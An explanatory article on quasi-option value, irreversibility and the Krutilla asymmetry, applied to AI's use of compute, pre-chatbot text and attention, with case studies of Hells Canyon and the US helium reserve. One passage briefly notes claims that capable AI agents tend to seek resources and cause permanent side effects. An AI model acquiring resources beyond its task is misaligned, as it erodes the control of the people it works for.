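# Irreversible resource use and AI: what natural-resource economics says about compute, public data and human attention

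## Why using a resource now can cost more than its price

Natural-resource economics studies how people use forests, fisheries, minerals, water and land over time. Much of it concerns ordinary scarcity. If a power station burns a tonne of coal today, nobody can burn that tonne next year, and a market price can take account of that. The problem is harder when using a resource now destroys a later use whose value nobody yet knows. Someone who pays the full market price may then still pay too little, because the price can leave out the chance to decide again with better information. In the 1970s economists worked out how to quantify the value of that chance, mostly with wild land in mind. The same problem now arises for resources used in artificial intelligence (AI), including computer chips, electricity, public text and people's attention.

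Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe a wild grass related to corn that botanists found in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico that was due for development. Corn has to be planted every year, which costs farmers in the United States about $150 per hectare on some 28 million hectares. Because the wild grass is a perennial, a successful hybrid might save around $4 billion a year. They call that figure highly conjectural (a perennial might yield less, for example), but no appraisal of the land made before the discovery could have included the grass at all.

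Their other example is the geysers of Yellowstone National Park, which can serve as a natural spectacle or as a source of geothermal power. If the country keeps the park and later badly needs the power, it can repeal the law that protects the geysers. If it taps the superheated water, the underground pressure falls and the eruptions stop, and no technique will bring back Old Faithful if the country regrets the choice. Either choice may turn out to be a mistake, but the country can correct it only if it kept the park.

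### Stocks, flows and who can take them

Economists use *conversion* to mean committing a resource that could serve many purposes to one narrow purpose, as when a farmer clears a forest to grow a single crop. A use is *irreversible* if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would cost more than it is worth.

The effect of using a resource now depends largely on whether it can be saved for later. A *stock*, such as gas underground, remains until someone uses it, so any gas left in the ground this year is still there for next year's owner. A *flow*, such as an hour of computing or of a person's attention, is lost unless someone uses it as it arrives, so leaving a computer idle for an hour gives nobody extra computing afterwards. People can still commit a flow in advance, by signing away next year's hours, and that commitment may be hard to undo even though no stock runs down.

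A resource, such as fish, is *rival* when one person's use leaves less for others. Text that a computer can copy is *non-rival* because copying leaves the original intact, so any harm from copying must come from something other than depletion. A resource is under *open access* when nobody can exclude others from taking it. Open access is a particular problem for rival resources, because someone who leaves a fish in the sea for next year may be leaving it for another boat to catch.

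*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's cost-benefit manual, gives three conditions under which delay can be valuable: the benefits are uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting will bring information that bears on the decision. The resource then has a *quasi-option value*, the expected gain from being able to act on that information if the resource has not yet been converted. The "quasi" distinguishes it from the older concept of option value, which depends on people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for a planner who cares only about average outcomes.

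### The two-period model

Two 1974 papers started this line of work. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can, in important cases, lower the activity's net benefit, so an efficient policy will generally restrict it somewhat. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion and called it the irreversibility effect. The notation below comes from *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997).

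A planner can convert a tract of land in the first period, in the second, or never. The variable d₁ equals 1 if the planner converts the land in the first period and 0 if not, and d₂ is defined the same way for the second. Conversion is permanent, so d₂ = 0 whenever d₁ = 1. The first-period benefit is B₁(d₁), and the second-period benefit is B₂(d₁ + d₂, θ), where θ is what the planner does not yet know about the future. The planner learns θ at the start of the second period whether or not anyone has converted the land, which is called *passive learning*.

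Suppose the planner does not discount the future. Converting the land now yields 5 in the first period and 50 in the second. Leaving it alone yields nothing in the first period. In the second, the unconverted land turns out to be worth either 100, with probability 0.4, or 0, with probability 0.6, and the planner can still convert it then and collect 50.

Take first a planner who ignores the prospect of learning and settles the second-period use in advance, on the basis of averages. The unconverted land is worth 40 on average and the converted land 50. An asterisk marks this planner's expected totals:

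V∗(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]} = 0 + max{40, 50} = 50

V∗(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] = 5 + 50 = 55

So this planner converts at once, 55 against 50. A planner who expects to learn will choose the better use after the news, and a circumflex marks the totals in that case:

V̂(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] = 0 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70

V̂(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] = 5 + 50 = 55

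This planner waits, 70 against 55. Converting early is worth 55 to both planners, because after conversion the news is of no use to anyone. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to the value of waiting:

V̂(0) − V∗(0) = 70 − 50 = 20

The 20 is the expected loss from ignoring the news. A planner who waited but ignored it would convert in the second period anyway, and four times in ten would give up land worth 100 to get 50. The expected loss is therefore 0.4 × 50 = 20.

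The quasi-option value can never be negative, because a planner who has the news can always ignore it and do what an uninformed planner would have done. The same result follows from Jensen's inequality, since the formulas for V̂(0) and V∗(0) differ only in the order of taking the average and taking the maximum. The inequality applies to convex functions, whose graphs bend upward. The average of such a function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. The value of the best use of the land is a convex function of the value of the unconverted land. It is flat at 50 until the unconverted land is worth 50, then rises one for one. At the average land value of 40 the function equals 50, but the average of its values at 0 and 100 is 70. The quasi-option value is zero when no possible news would change the choice. If the good outcome were 45 instead of 100, for example, the planner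 would convert the land in either case.

The case for waiting depends on every one of the conditions. If everybody knew that the unconverted land would be worth exactly 40, or if its value stayed unknown until after the second decision, waiting would bring 50 and converting now would bring 55. If the planner could undo conversion at no cost, converting now would bring 5 at once and either 100 or 50 later, depending on the news. The expected total would be 75, against 70 for waiting.

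A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify waiting. If the immediate payoff rises from 5 to 25, the quasi-option value is still 20, because it is defined for a planner who has waited. But converting now is better, since it brings 75 and waiting still brings 70.

Fisher and Krutilla interpret quasi-option value as a subsidy. If a planner who ignores learning receives a bonus of 20 for leaving the land alone, that planner will compare 70 for waiting with 55 for converting and choose correctly. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, adds that a planner who already takes the coming news into account needs no subsidy, and that paying one would distort the decision. Suppose the immediate payoff is 30. Converting is then worth 80 and waiting 70, so a bonus of 20 for waiting would lead this planner to the wrong choice. The OECD chapter makes much the same point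 for cost-benefit analysts. Quasi-option value measures the gain from better decision-making, rather than a separate benefit of a forest like timber or clean water, and anyone who has worked through the whole decision tree has already counted it.

The model also assumes passive learning, in which information arrives whether or not anyone converts the resource. Fisher and Krutilla defend this assumption for wild species, since people learn what a plant is good for by studying it, not by clearing its habitat. Under *active learning*, where information arrives only if someone converts at least part of the resource, some early conversion can be worthwhile.

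### Two option values and a dispute about them

Firms face a similar problem when they build factories. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck treated a firm's opportunity to invest as a kind of financial option, which the firm can use now or keep for later. The *Dixit–Pindyck option value* is the gain from being allowed to postpone an investment, net of what the investor loses by waiting. It equals the best result for someone who can invest now or later, and who will learn in between, minus the best result for someone who must invest now or never. In the example, the planner who can wait gets 70. The planner with a now-or-never offer converts, because converting yields 55 and refusing for good yields an average of 40. The Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore 70 − 55 = 15.

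In a 1997 paper, Fisher tried to show that this value and the quasi-option value are the same, which would have let environmental economists use the many existing results on financial options. The proof subtracts one maximum from another. The planner gets the larger of 55 (convert) and 70 (wait) with learning, and the larger of 55 (convert) and 50 (wait) without it. Fisher dropped the terms for converting because they are identical, then subtracted the remaining terms to get 70 − 50 = 20, the quasi-option value. But identical terms inside two maxima do not cancel. The maxima are 70 and 55, so their difference is 15.

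*The Dixit–Pindyck and the Arrow–Fisher–Hanemann–Henry option values are not equivalent* (Mensink and Requate, 2005) identified the flaw. (Arrow, Fisher, Hanemann and Henry represent the environmental tradition.) The paper splits the Dixit–Pindyck value into the quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", the gain or loss from delay when no news is coming. In the example, delay without news turns 55 into 50, so the pure postponement value is −5. Adding this to the quasi-option value of 20 gives the Dixit–Pindyck value of 15. According to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015), Fisher conceded the point in 2005. The two values also differ in Dixit and Pindyck's own factory example, for which the same paper calculates a Dixit–Pindyck value of 173 and a quasi-option value of 227.

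Fisher was right in some cases. Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, found that the two option values are equal when even a planner who expects no news would choose to wait, provided that the comparison allows that planner to convert later. If conversion costs 5 in the first period instead of earning 5, waiting is better even without news, 50 against 45, and both values are 70 − 50 = 20. If the planner who expects no news had to choose between converting now and never converting, the best result would be 45, and the Dixit–Pindyck value would be 25.

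Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) states the difference most clearly: quasi-option value is the value of learning if the planner preserves the resource, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preserving it if the planner will learn. The longer working paper, *What's the Option?* (2013), shows how to use each in a cost-benefit test. If the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, the planner should wait. If it is zero, the usual rule applies, and the planner goes ahead if the net present value (the expected benefits of converting now, less those of never converting) is positive.

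Using quasi-option value takes more care. In the example, the net present value is 55 − 40 = 15, which is less than the quasi-option value of 20, so the planner should wait. If the net present value were above 20, the planner would also need what Traeger calls the simple option value. This is the gain from being free to convert later even if no news arrives, here 50 − 40 = 10. Converting at once is right only if the net present value exceeds the sum of the two option values, 30. If the immediate payoff were 17, for example, the net present value would be 27. That exceeds the quasi-option value, but waiting would still be better because it is worth 70, while converting at once is worth 67.

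Part of the confusion is that "quasi-option value" has more than one definition. The OECD chapter recommends using the term for the gain from waiting compared with the better of two immediate commitments, converting or preserving forever. In this example, that is the Dixit–Pindyck figure. Mäler uses the term for the gain from waiting compared with preserving forever. The same set of payoffs therefore gives three different "quasi-option values", depending on the author.

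| What waiting with news is compared with | Calculation | Result | Who calls it quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting without news | 70 − 50 | 20 | Fisher; Traeger |
| The better of converting now and never converting | 70 − 55 | 15 | OECD |
| Never converting | 70 − 40 | 30 | Mäler |

From here on the term means the figure of 20.

There is little evidence on how large such values are in practice. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. It also cites a survey about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, in which people implicitly wanted compensation for giving up a year to learn more. That compensation came to over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement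 on average. The survey asked 158 people about hypothetical choices, so the percentage deserves little weight. Still, the two results differ enough that analysts should calculate the value of waiting for each case rather than assume it is large or small.

### Degrees of irreversibility

The example so far treats conversion as permanent, but few real cases are completely irreversible. Fisher and Krutilla describe irreversibility as a matter of degree. A manufacturer who makes too much of a product one month can make less the next with negligible loss, but one who builds too large a plant is stuck with it for years. If loggers clear an old forest, the original mix of species may take centuries to return, if it returns at all. Even a convincing restoration may not satisfy everyone, just as a superb forgery does not satisfy an art collector, but it may be enough for the many visitors who only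 want a pleasant place to camp.

To put this into the model, suppose the planner can undo an early conversion in the second period at a cost c, in time to collect the full 100 if the news is good. If the news is bad, the planner leaves the land converted and collects 50. As long as c is below 50, so that restoration is worth the trouble after good news, converting now brings

5 + 0.4 × (100 − c) + 0.6 × 50 = 75 − 0.4c

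Waiting brings 70, so converting now is better only when the restoration cost c is less than 12.5, an eighth of what the land is worth in the good state. If c is between 12.5 and 50, a planner who converted now would restore the land after good news, but waiting would still have been better. Above 50, nobody would pay for restoration, so conversion is economically irreversible even if an engineer could reverse it.

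The threshold exists because a planner who can undo a conversion also benefits from new information. William Michael Hanemann, one of the four economists in the environmental tradition, expressed the option value as a difference. In Aslaksen and Synnestvedt's restatement, it is the value of information to someone who has waited minus its value to someone who has converted. Under full irreversibility, information is worth nothing to someone who has converted, so the difference is 20. If restoration costs 10, information is worth 16 to that person (71 instead of 55), and the advantage of having waited shrinks to 4. The planner would have to give up 5 to gain that 4, so waiting is not worthwhile.

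Mäler shows that costly restoration changes the theory more generally. If conversion is permanent and each period's benefits depend only on how much land is in use in that period, the prospect of more information never justifies more early development, even if the planner can develop any fraction of the land. This rule no longer holds once the planner can restore land at a constant cost per unit. The prospect of better information is then a reason to reduce early use if it is large, but can be a reason to increase it if it is small. Mäler suggests that this may explain why serious scholars have drawn opposite conclusions about greenhouse gas emissions from the same uncertainty. The general case for caution returns if the marginal cost of restoration starts from zero, so the result also depends on the shape of the cost function.

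Some of the standard conclusions depend on the choice being all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, warns that they need modification when partial development is possible. This matters little for a single dam, which is either built or not, but it matters more for resources that people can use a part at a time.

Planners often do not know whether a conversion is reversible. Mäler finds that the best amount of development then lies between the best amounts for a reversible and an irreversible change, and that it falls as irreversibility becomes more likely. In the running example, suppose conversion is permanent with probability p and otherwise costs nothing to undo. Converting now is worth 75 − 20p on average, so waiting is better once p exceeds one in four, even if the change is probably reversible.

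### AI and the people and agents that take resources

Resource acquisition in AI can mean that people commit resources to AI or that an AI system acquires resources itself. Companies and governments buy *compute*, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models, and commit electricity and land to supplying it. Developers also collect text from public websites. An *AI agent*, a system that takes actions in several steps toward a goal, usually with software tools, may itself decide how much of a shared budget to spend or how many fish to catch in a simulated sea. Some researchers argue that capable agents will tend to seek resources whatever their goals. An agent can also cause a *side effect*, a change to its surroundings that its task did not require, and some side effects are permanent.

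The model applies to either kind only as far as its assumptions hold, so it helps to ask what is permanently lost in each case. The answer often depends on whose losses are counted. Fisher and Krutilla note that money sunk in an oversized plant is gone for the investor but hardly matters to the economy as a whole, whereas the loss of a species matters to everyone. Similarly, a company stuck with chips it does not need has made an irreversible investment, but its accounts do not show whether anyone else has lost anything.

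The result also depends on which action is treated as irreversible. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, applies the option argument to AI legislation and finds value in not passing bills yet. It treats the law as the commitment and delay as the flexible choice. Someone who regards the spread of the technology as the commitment could use the same calculation to recommend restraint in deploying it. The OECD chapter describes this structure in climate policy, where money spent on controls may be unrecoverable, and the warming that happens while controls are delayed may be irreversible too. Choosing between the two descriptions requires evidence about what people can undo, which the formula doesn't provide. Legislatures can repeal their laws, for example, as the Yellowstone case illustrates.

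In the model, a single planner waits, receives new information and acts on it. In practice, the information may reach a company but not the people who bear the loss, or it may arrive too late to affect the decision. If no information that could arrive would change the choice, the quasi-option value is zero, however uncertain the future looks.

The planner in the example can wait because the land will still be there in the second period, but under open access it may not be. Suppose a competitor will take all of it during the wait with probability r. Waiting is then worth (1 − r) × 70 to the planner, which falls below the 55 from using the land now once r passes about 21%. Past that point, no individual user has a reason to wait, even though the quasi-option value of leaving the land alone is still 20 for society.

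## Hells Canyon: a hydroelectric dam against a wild river

The Snake River forms the border between Idaho and Oregon in Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America. The canyon's narrow floor, steep walls and heavy flow make it an excellent site for a hydroelectric dam. In the 1950s and 1960s several companies and agencies wanted to build one there, and the dispute led economists to estimate how much the wild canyon would have to be worth to justify leaving it undammed. They relied on forecasts that the dam would become less valuable every year and the canyon more valuable, rather than on the value of waiting for new information, which the two-period model uses.

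In 1958 the Pacific Northwest Power Company, a joint venture of four private utilities, asked the Federal Power Commission for a license to build a dam at High Mountain Sheep. According to a history of the canyon by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning agency, the dam would have been 670 feet high and created a reservoir 58 miles long. A group of public utilities in Washington State proposed a 700-foot dam slightly farther downstream, which would also have cut salmon off from a major tributary. The Department of the Interior asked for a delay to study the fish, then argued that the federal government should build any dam itself. The Commission licensed the private project in 1964, and the department sued.

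In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back to the Commission and told it to consider whether the dam should be built at all. Until then the proceedings had mostly concerned who should build it. The Commission now had to weigh the effects on salmon and other wildlife, and the public interest in keeping some rivers wild. It also had to consider other sources of power, and the Court cited a forecast that nuclear energy would meet most of the world's energy needs by the middle of the twenty-first century.

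John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, was one of the experts who then testified. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) describes how much his views had changed. In a 1958 book, Krutilla and Otto Eckstein had compared rival plans for damming the same canyon by their power, flood control and navigation, and had treated the appeal of wilderness as outside economics. By 1967 Krutilla was arguing that if people care about a canyon, its loss is an economic cost like any other. He took that argument to the Commission in 1969.

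### Benefits that move in opposite directions

A household gets the same light from a kilowatt-hour whether it comes from falling water, coal or uranium. Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, therefore measured the dam's yearly benefit as the money it would save over the cheapest alternative, a thermal power station (which runs on steam from burning fuel or a nuclear reactor). A dam's technology, and so its costs, are largely fixed once it is built, while thermal stations wear out sooner and utilities replace them with better ones. The cost of thermal power had fallen by about 4.5% a year over the previous two decades, and if it kept falling, the dam's yearly savings would shrink.

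Nobody can make another Hells Canyon, however, and few other places offer the same experience. As population and incomes grow, more people want to visit and each is willing to pay more. Krutilla's asymmetry is that technical progress lowers the canyon's value as a power site but does not add to the supply of wild canyons.

To put it into a formula, let D₀ be the dam's benefit in the base year and P₀ the benefit of preserving the canyon. The discount rate i is the yearly rate at which economists mark down later benefits, r is the rate of technical progress in thermal power, and α is the growth rate of the canyon's benefit. The present values, summed over the years t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are

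PV(canyon) = Σ P₀(1 + α)ᵗ / (1 + i)ᵗ

PV(dam) = Σ D₀ / [(1 + r)ᵗ(1 + i)ᵗ]

Growth in the canyon's benefit offsets the discounting, whereas technical progress acts like a second discount rate on the dam. At a discount rate of 9%, a constant annual benefit that lasts forever is worth 1/0.09, or about 11 times its first payment. If the benefit grows by 5% a year, it is worth 1/(0.09 − 0.05) = 25 times the first payment. If it shrinks by 4% a year, it is worth 1/(0.09 + 0.04), or about 7.7 times. (The formula for the dam divides by 1.04 each year, which is a slightly slower decline and gives 7.8.) At these rates, the canyon would be worth more than the dam even if its first-year benefit were only a third as large.

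If the benefit grows at least as fast as the discount rate, the formula's sum over all future years is infinite. Anyone who uses the formula for a real decision therefore has to say when the growth will slow down.

### The required first-year benefit

Krutilla and Cicchetti could not measure everything the canyon was worth, so they calculated how large the first-year benefit of preserving it would need to be for preservation to have the same present value as the dam. They divided the dam's present value by the present value of a benefit that starts at one dollar in the first year and grows as they expected the canyon's benefits to grow.

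For the dam, they modeled how utilities use thermal stations. A new station runs at 90% of capacity, then a little less each year as newer stations produce more of the power, until it retires after thirty years. With technical progress of 4% a year and a discount rate of 9%, a conventional analysis that ignored these changes would overstate the dam's gross benefits by only 7% or 8%. Correcting for them cut the dam's net value by about half, because its power was only slightly cheaper than thermal power. For example, if thermal power cost 100 and the dam's power cost 86, the dam would save 14. Cutting the thermal cost by 7%, to 93, would halve that saving. After the correction, the dam was worth $13,809,000, including flood control and some smaller benefits.

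For the canyon, they assumed that what people would pay for a given number of visits would grow by 5% a year. The number of visits people wanted to make would grow by 10% a year at first. After twenty years the canyon would be full, managers would have to ration entry, and growth in demand would begin to slow, until in year fifty it matched population growth. On these assumptions, a dollar of first-year benefit was worth $172.35. The required first-year benefit was therefore

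$13,809,000 / $172.35 = $80,122

They compared this with figures from a survey by the Oregon and Idaho game departments, projected to 1976. The dam would eliminate 84,000 visitor days on the river, which they valued at $5 each, and 8,000 days of hunting, which they valued at $10 or $25 each. It would also make another 29,000 days of hunting less enjoyable, a loss they valued at $10 a day. These losses totaled $895,000, about eleven times what was required. A conventional analysis would have compared the same $895,000 with $2.9 million, the dam's average yearly benefit with no allowance for technical progress, and favored the dam.

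The economists set the dollar values per day by their own judgment rather than from a study of demand. This hardly affects the result, because the canyon would still pass if each day were worth a tenth of the assumed amount. It would also pass without the projection to 1976, since the visitor numbers for 1969 give a total of about $600,000.

The growth assumptions matter much more. The conventional threshold of $2.9 million is 36 times the threshold of $80,122, mostly because of assumed growth in the canyon's annual benefit. At a 9% discount rate, a constant benefit of $1 a year for fifty years has a present value of about $11. Growth in demand raises the present value of a benefit that starts at $1 a year to $172.35, about sixteen times as much. Cheaper thermal power accounts for the remaining factor of a little over two. The canyon's benefit grows by more than 15% a year for the first twenty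 years, which is faster than the discount rate. Those years contribute only about $40 of the $172.35, so more than three quarters of the canyon's estimated value comes from benefits more than twenty years away.

Krutilla and Cicchetti tested how much the required benefit changed when they altered each assumption by 25%, using the 9% discount rate.

| Assumption | Change | Effect on the required first-year benefit |
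|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in willingness to pay | 4% to 5% | 39–49% |
| Years until the canyon is full | 20 to 25 | 30–40% |
| Yearly technical progress in thermal power | 4% to 5% | 25% |
| Initial yearly growth in visits demanded | 10% to 12.5% | −4% to +7% |
| Years until growth in visits matches population growth | 40 to 50 | 3% |

The discount rate made little difference here, although it often decides arguments about the distant future. Raising it from 8% to 10% increased the required benefit only from $70,363 to $80,888, because a higher rate reduces the value of the dam as well as the canyon. Across all the published combinations of assumptions, the required benefit ranged from about $40,000 to $147,000, and even the highest figure is only a sixth of the estimated recreation losses.

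Compound growth over many decades can produce absurd results, so the economists also checked whether the final years looked plausible. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972) report that the implied price of a visit in the last year, relative to income, was equivalent to a fee of about $10 when they wrote, which seems modest for a day in the deepest gorge on the continent.

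Krutilla and Cicchetti's table of losses ends with items they did not evaluate, including damage to fish outside the area and the "option value" of the canyon's rare geology and wildlife. The case against the dam therefore did not depend on option value. They noted that it might be decisive in a closer comparison, but Hells Canyon provides no evidence of its size.

Fisher and colleagues also concluded that if the dam's benefits were going to keep falling relative to the canyon's, the dam should be built "immediately, if at all". Waiting would not help, because a dam that was not worth building in 1972 would be worth even less in 1982. They added that people could revise a decision not to build if something unexpected happened, such as a reversal of the long decline in energy costs.

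### After 1972

Energy costs did reverse. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of American coal power from 1882 to 2006. The average efficiency of coal plants stopped improving in the 1960s, at around 32–34%. Construction costs fell until 1970, rose until 1990, partly because of pollution controls, and then leveled off. Coal prices jumped in 1973 and 1974. *Forward into the Past* (1992), a study of nearly all fossil-fuel generating capacity in the United States, found that labor productivity and fuel efficiency rose rapidly until the late 1960s and then deteriorated, especially in newly built plants. *Fifteen Years Later Whither Restructuring in the American Electric Utility System*, an essay from Technology's Stories, calls the change "technological stasis" and attributes it to the behavior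 of utility executives, engineers and manufacturers as well as to hardware problems.

Fisher and colleagues admitted that their model described fossil-fuel power in the past, but they expected nuclear reactors to bring down costs at least as fast. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), the cost of nuclear power has instead tended to rise, in the United States and worldwide.

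The economists took their rates of technical progress from data for 1950 to 1968, and the trend ended at about the same time as the data. They tested rates between 3% and 5%, but not zero or negative rates. A rate of zero would have made the dam worth about twice as much and raised the required first-year benefit to about $160,000. That is still far below $895,000, so the verdict would not have changed.

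Rising costs are a more serious problem for the forecast. The dam would have had to be worth about $154 million, eleven times the published estimate, to match the value of the canyon. But the dam's value was a small difference between two large costs, so it would have risen quickly with the price of thermal power. If the correction for technical progress cut gross benefits by 7% and net value by half, a rough calculation suggests that thermal power would have had to average about 65% above its starting cost over the dam's life. After the 1970s, even that big an increase no longer looks impossible, so the conclusion was less secure than the sensitivity tests made it appear.

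McNerney and colleagues also give a reason to expect the asymmetry to weaken over time. Engineers can keep making power stations cheaper, but the price of coal, a traded commodity, fluctuates with no long-term trend. The cost of coal therefore limits how cheap coal-fired electricity can become, and the same kind of limit applies to other substitutes that depend on a commodity.

People could still act on the reversal because the canyon had not been flooded. In *Public Law 94-199* (1975), the U.S. Congress created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area and barred the Commission from licensing any new dam inside it. The law settled what the canyon would be used for, although a later Congress could repeal it. Its passage does not show whether visits grew as quickly as the economists had forecast.

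Farther upstream, however, the Idaho Power Company completed three dams between 1958 and 1967, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's history. The first, Brownlee, took only 33 months from license to reservoir. The company hung a plastic net 120 feet deep across the reservoir to collect young salmon heading for the sea, planning to truck them around the dam. Many fish went through or under the net, and more than expected ended up in the turbines. In 1963 the Commission ordered the company to abandon the net, and the company turned to hatcheries. None of the three dams has fish passage today, and a 2018 agreement between Oregon, Idaho and the company did not require it.

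People learned only after building the dam that the net would not work, which was too late to affect the decision to build it. Removing the dam would not restore the old river. Fisher and Krutilla point out that sediment settles in the still water of a reservoir and that soaked banks can collapse when the water level drops, as happened at Brownlee. After removal, the river would run over different ground than it did before the dam was built, and different plants and animals would live there.

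### Which uses of AI resemble the dam

An AI project has Krutilla's asymmetry if newer technology will soon supersede its benefits, and if what people give up for it cannot be remade and has no close substitute. Many AI projects probably meet the first condition far more clearly than the dam did. If a project's yearly benefit falls by 30% a year, then at a 9% discount rate the project is worth only about 2.6 times its first-year benefit. A resource with a constant yearly value is worth about 11 times that value. The resource would therefore be worth more than the project even if its first-year value were only a quarter of the project's first-year benefit and demand for it never grew.

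But the benefit of the conversion itself has to fall over time, not just the value of the equipment. The dam would have committed the canyon to one design for decades, but a data center's owner can replace old chips with newer, cheaper ones in the same building, so the site can stay valuable even as each generation of chips becomes obsolete. Most sites also fail the other condition, because one piece of ordinary industrial land is much like another. A data center would be closer to the Hells Canyon case if it permanently drained an aquifer or destroyed the only habitat of some species.

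Fisher and Krutilla distinguish the loss of one animal from the loss of the last breeding pair, which is irreversible because it also destroys the genetic information needed to produce more. Similarly, whether a loss of data is irreversible depends on whether other copies exist. Training a model on a public archive leaves the archive intact, and a company that cuts up a book to scan it destroys very little if libraries hold other copies.

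Text that people wrote before chatbots existed is a better candidate. Nobody can produce any more of it, and it may become more valuable to researchers who need writing they know to be human. If someone mixed machine-written text into the only surviving copy of an undated archive, it might be impossible to separate the two, and the model they did this for could be out of date within a year or two. An online community of volunteers could be another example, if its members left because of an AI service and never came back. That loss is much less certain to be permanent than the loss of a canyon, because people might be able to rebuild the community.

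The required-first-year-benefit method is useful here because it does not need a full valuation of what might be lost. An AI project that brings in $1 million in its first year and 30% less each year after that has a present value of about $2.6 million. If the benefit of the threatened resource grows by 5% a year, it needs to be worth only about $103,000 in the first year to justify leaving the resource alone. An analyst can check whether the benefits that are easy to measure already exceed that amount.

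The growth rate still has to be justified, as it did at Hells Canyon. AI may also produce good substitutes for the lost resource, which no power station could do for the canyon. If those substitutes reduced the resource's benefit by 4% a year, the required first-year benefit would be about $333,000.

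## Helium: a gas vented, stored, sold off and then scarce

Saving helium for later usually costs money now, whereas keeping Hells Canyon wild only required people not to build a dam. This is because helium comes out of the ground mixed with natural gas, which companies extract for fuel whether or not anyone wants the helium. The United States spent more than a decade building up a national helium reserve and then two decades selling it. The government completed the sale in 2024, less than two years before a war cut off about 30% of the world's supply.

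Helium forms underground as uranium and thorium decay. Most of it seeps to the surface, but some collects under the same rock that traps natural gas. Helium doesn't burn, so unless someone separates it first, it escapes into the air when the gas is burned. Venting helium is economically irreversible because air contains only about five parts per million of it, which makes recovery far more expensive. GAO's *Unique Helium Resources Are Wasting* (1979), a report from the audit office of the U.S. Congress, put the cost of recovering helium from rich natural gas at about $13 per thousand cubic feet (the unit for all the prices below), and from air at about $2,000. Recovering a billion cubic feet from air would also take as much energy as 18% of yearly U.S. coal output.

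Helium in an untouched gas field is a stock, but once a company starts producing the gas, the helium becomes a flow that is lost unless someone captures it as it arrives. The National Research Council points out in *Selling the Nation's Helium Reserve* (2010) that helium reserves, unlike oil and gas reserves, do not stay in place until somebody finds them worth extracting. In the late 1970s, about 13 billion cubic feet of helium escaped each year in the United States, roughly eighteen times what the country used.

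### The federal reserve

In the Helium Act of 1960, Congress set up a program to buy and store helium. The Bureau of Mines signed 22-year contracts with four companies, which built five extraction plants. The bureau paid about $11 per thousand cubic feet and piped the helium into a partly depleted gas field near Amarillo, Texas. It could borrow from the Treasury for this and planned to repay the loans by selling helium at $35.

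The plan assumed that the bureau would be the only seller, but private producers undercut its price of $35. By 1970 they were charging $21 and had more than half of the domestic market. The law required federal agencies to buy from the bureau, but they needed less helium than expected. Stroup and Shaw (1985), in *Helium*, describe how the Defense Department replaced its Atlas missiles, which used helium to pressurize their fuel, with Minutemen, which did not. The Weather Bureau and the Atomic Energy Commission switched to cheaper gases. In 1969 GAO suggested ending some of the contracts. The bureau stopped accepting helium in November 1973, and the companies sued. By then the reserve held about 35 billion cubic feet, more than fifty times the country's yearly consumption.

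### The Hotelling rule and by-products

In 1931 the economist Harold Hotelling worked out when the owner of an exhaustible resource should sell it. Suppose a unit costs c to extract, and sells for p₀ this year and p₁ next year. An owner who sells now and invests the profit at interest rate r will have (1 + r)(p₀ − c) next year. An owner who waits will have p₁ − c. If waiting pays better, owners hold back, which raises this year's price and lowers next year's. If selling now pays better, the opposite happens. The adjustment stops when owners are indifferent:

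p₁ − c = (1 + r)(p₀ − c)

This is the *Hotelling rule*, under which the price net of extraction cost rises at the interest rate. It assumes that owners compete, nobody else can take what they leave in the ground, and owners have a fair idea of future prices. Under those conditions, a market saves some of the resource for later without a government reserve.

Because helium comes up with natural gas, an owner deciding when to extract has to consider both. Suppose a quantity of natural gas would bring a profit of $100 and the helium in it a profit of $1. The interest rate is 5%, and the profit is growing by 3% a year on the gas and 10% a year on the helium. An owner who could leave just the helium underground would do so, because its profit is growing faster than the interest rate. But leaving both for a year would bring $103 + $1.10 = $104.10, whereas selling both now and investing the money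 would bring $101 × 1.05 = $106.05. So the owner extracts both now. The profit on the helium would have to be more than $40, instead of $1, to make waiting worthwhile.

The owner must then decide whether to separate the helium or vent it. From this point, the rule can apply only to helium that somebody has paid to separate and store. If nobody expects a future price high enough to cover that cost with interest, the helium escapes. In the model Epple and Lave (1980) present in *Helium*, natural gas production determines how much helium becomes available each year.

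The law sometimes made venting more likely. Stroup and Shaw report that companies at the Riley Ridge field in Wyoming could lease federal gas but not the helium in it, so they had to vent the helium unless the government took it or sold the rights. Their leases also set a deadline for producing the gas. GAO wanted the government to consider leaving some helium-rich fields untouched, but the Interior Department replied that this might conflict with national energy policy.

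Data can disappear in a similar way. If a company closes an old online service because it loses money, the discussions on it may be lost unless someone copies them before the company's deadline. This can happen even to discussions that might have become valuable later.

### What it costs to save helium

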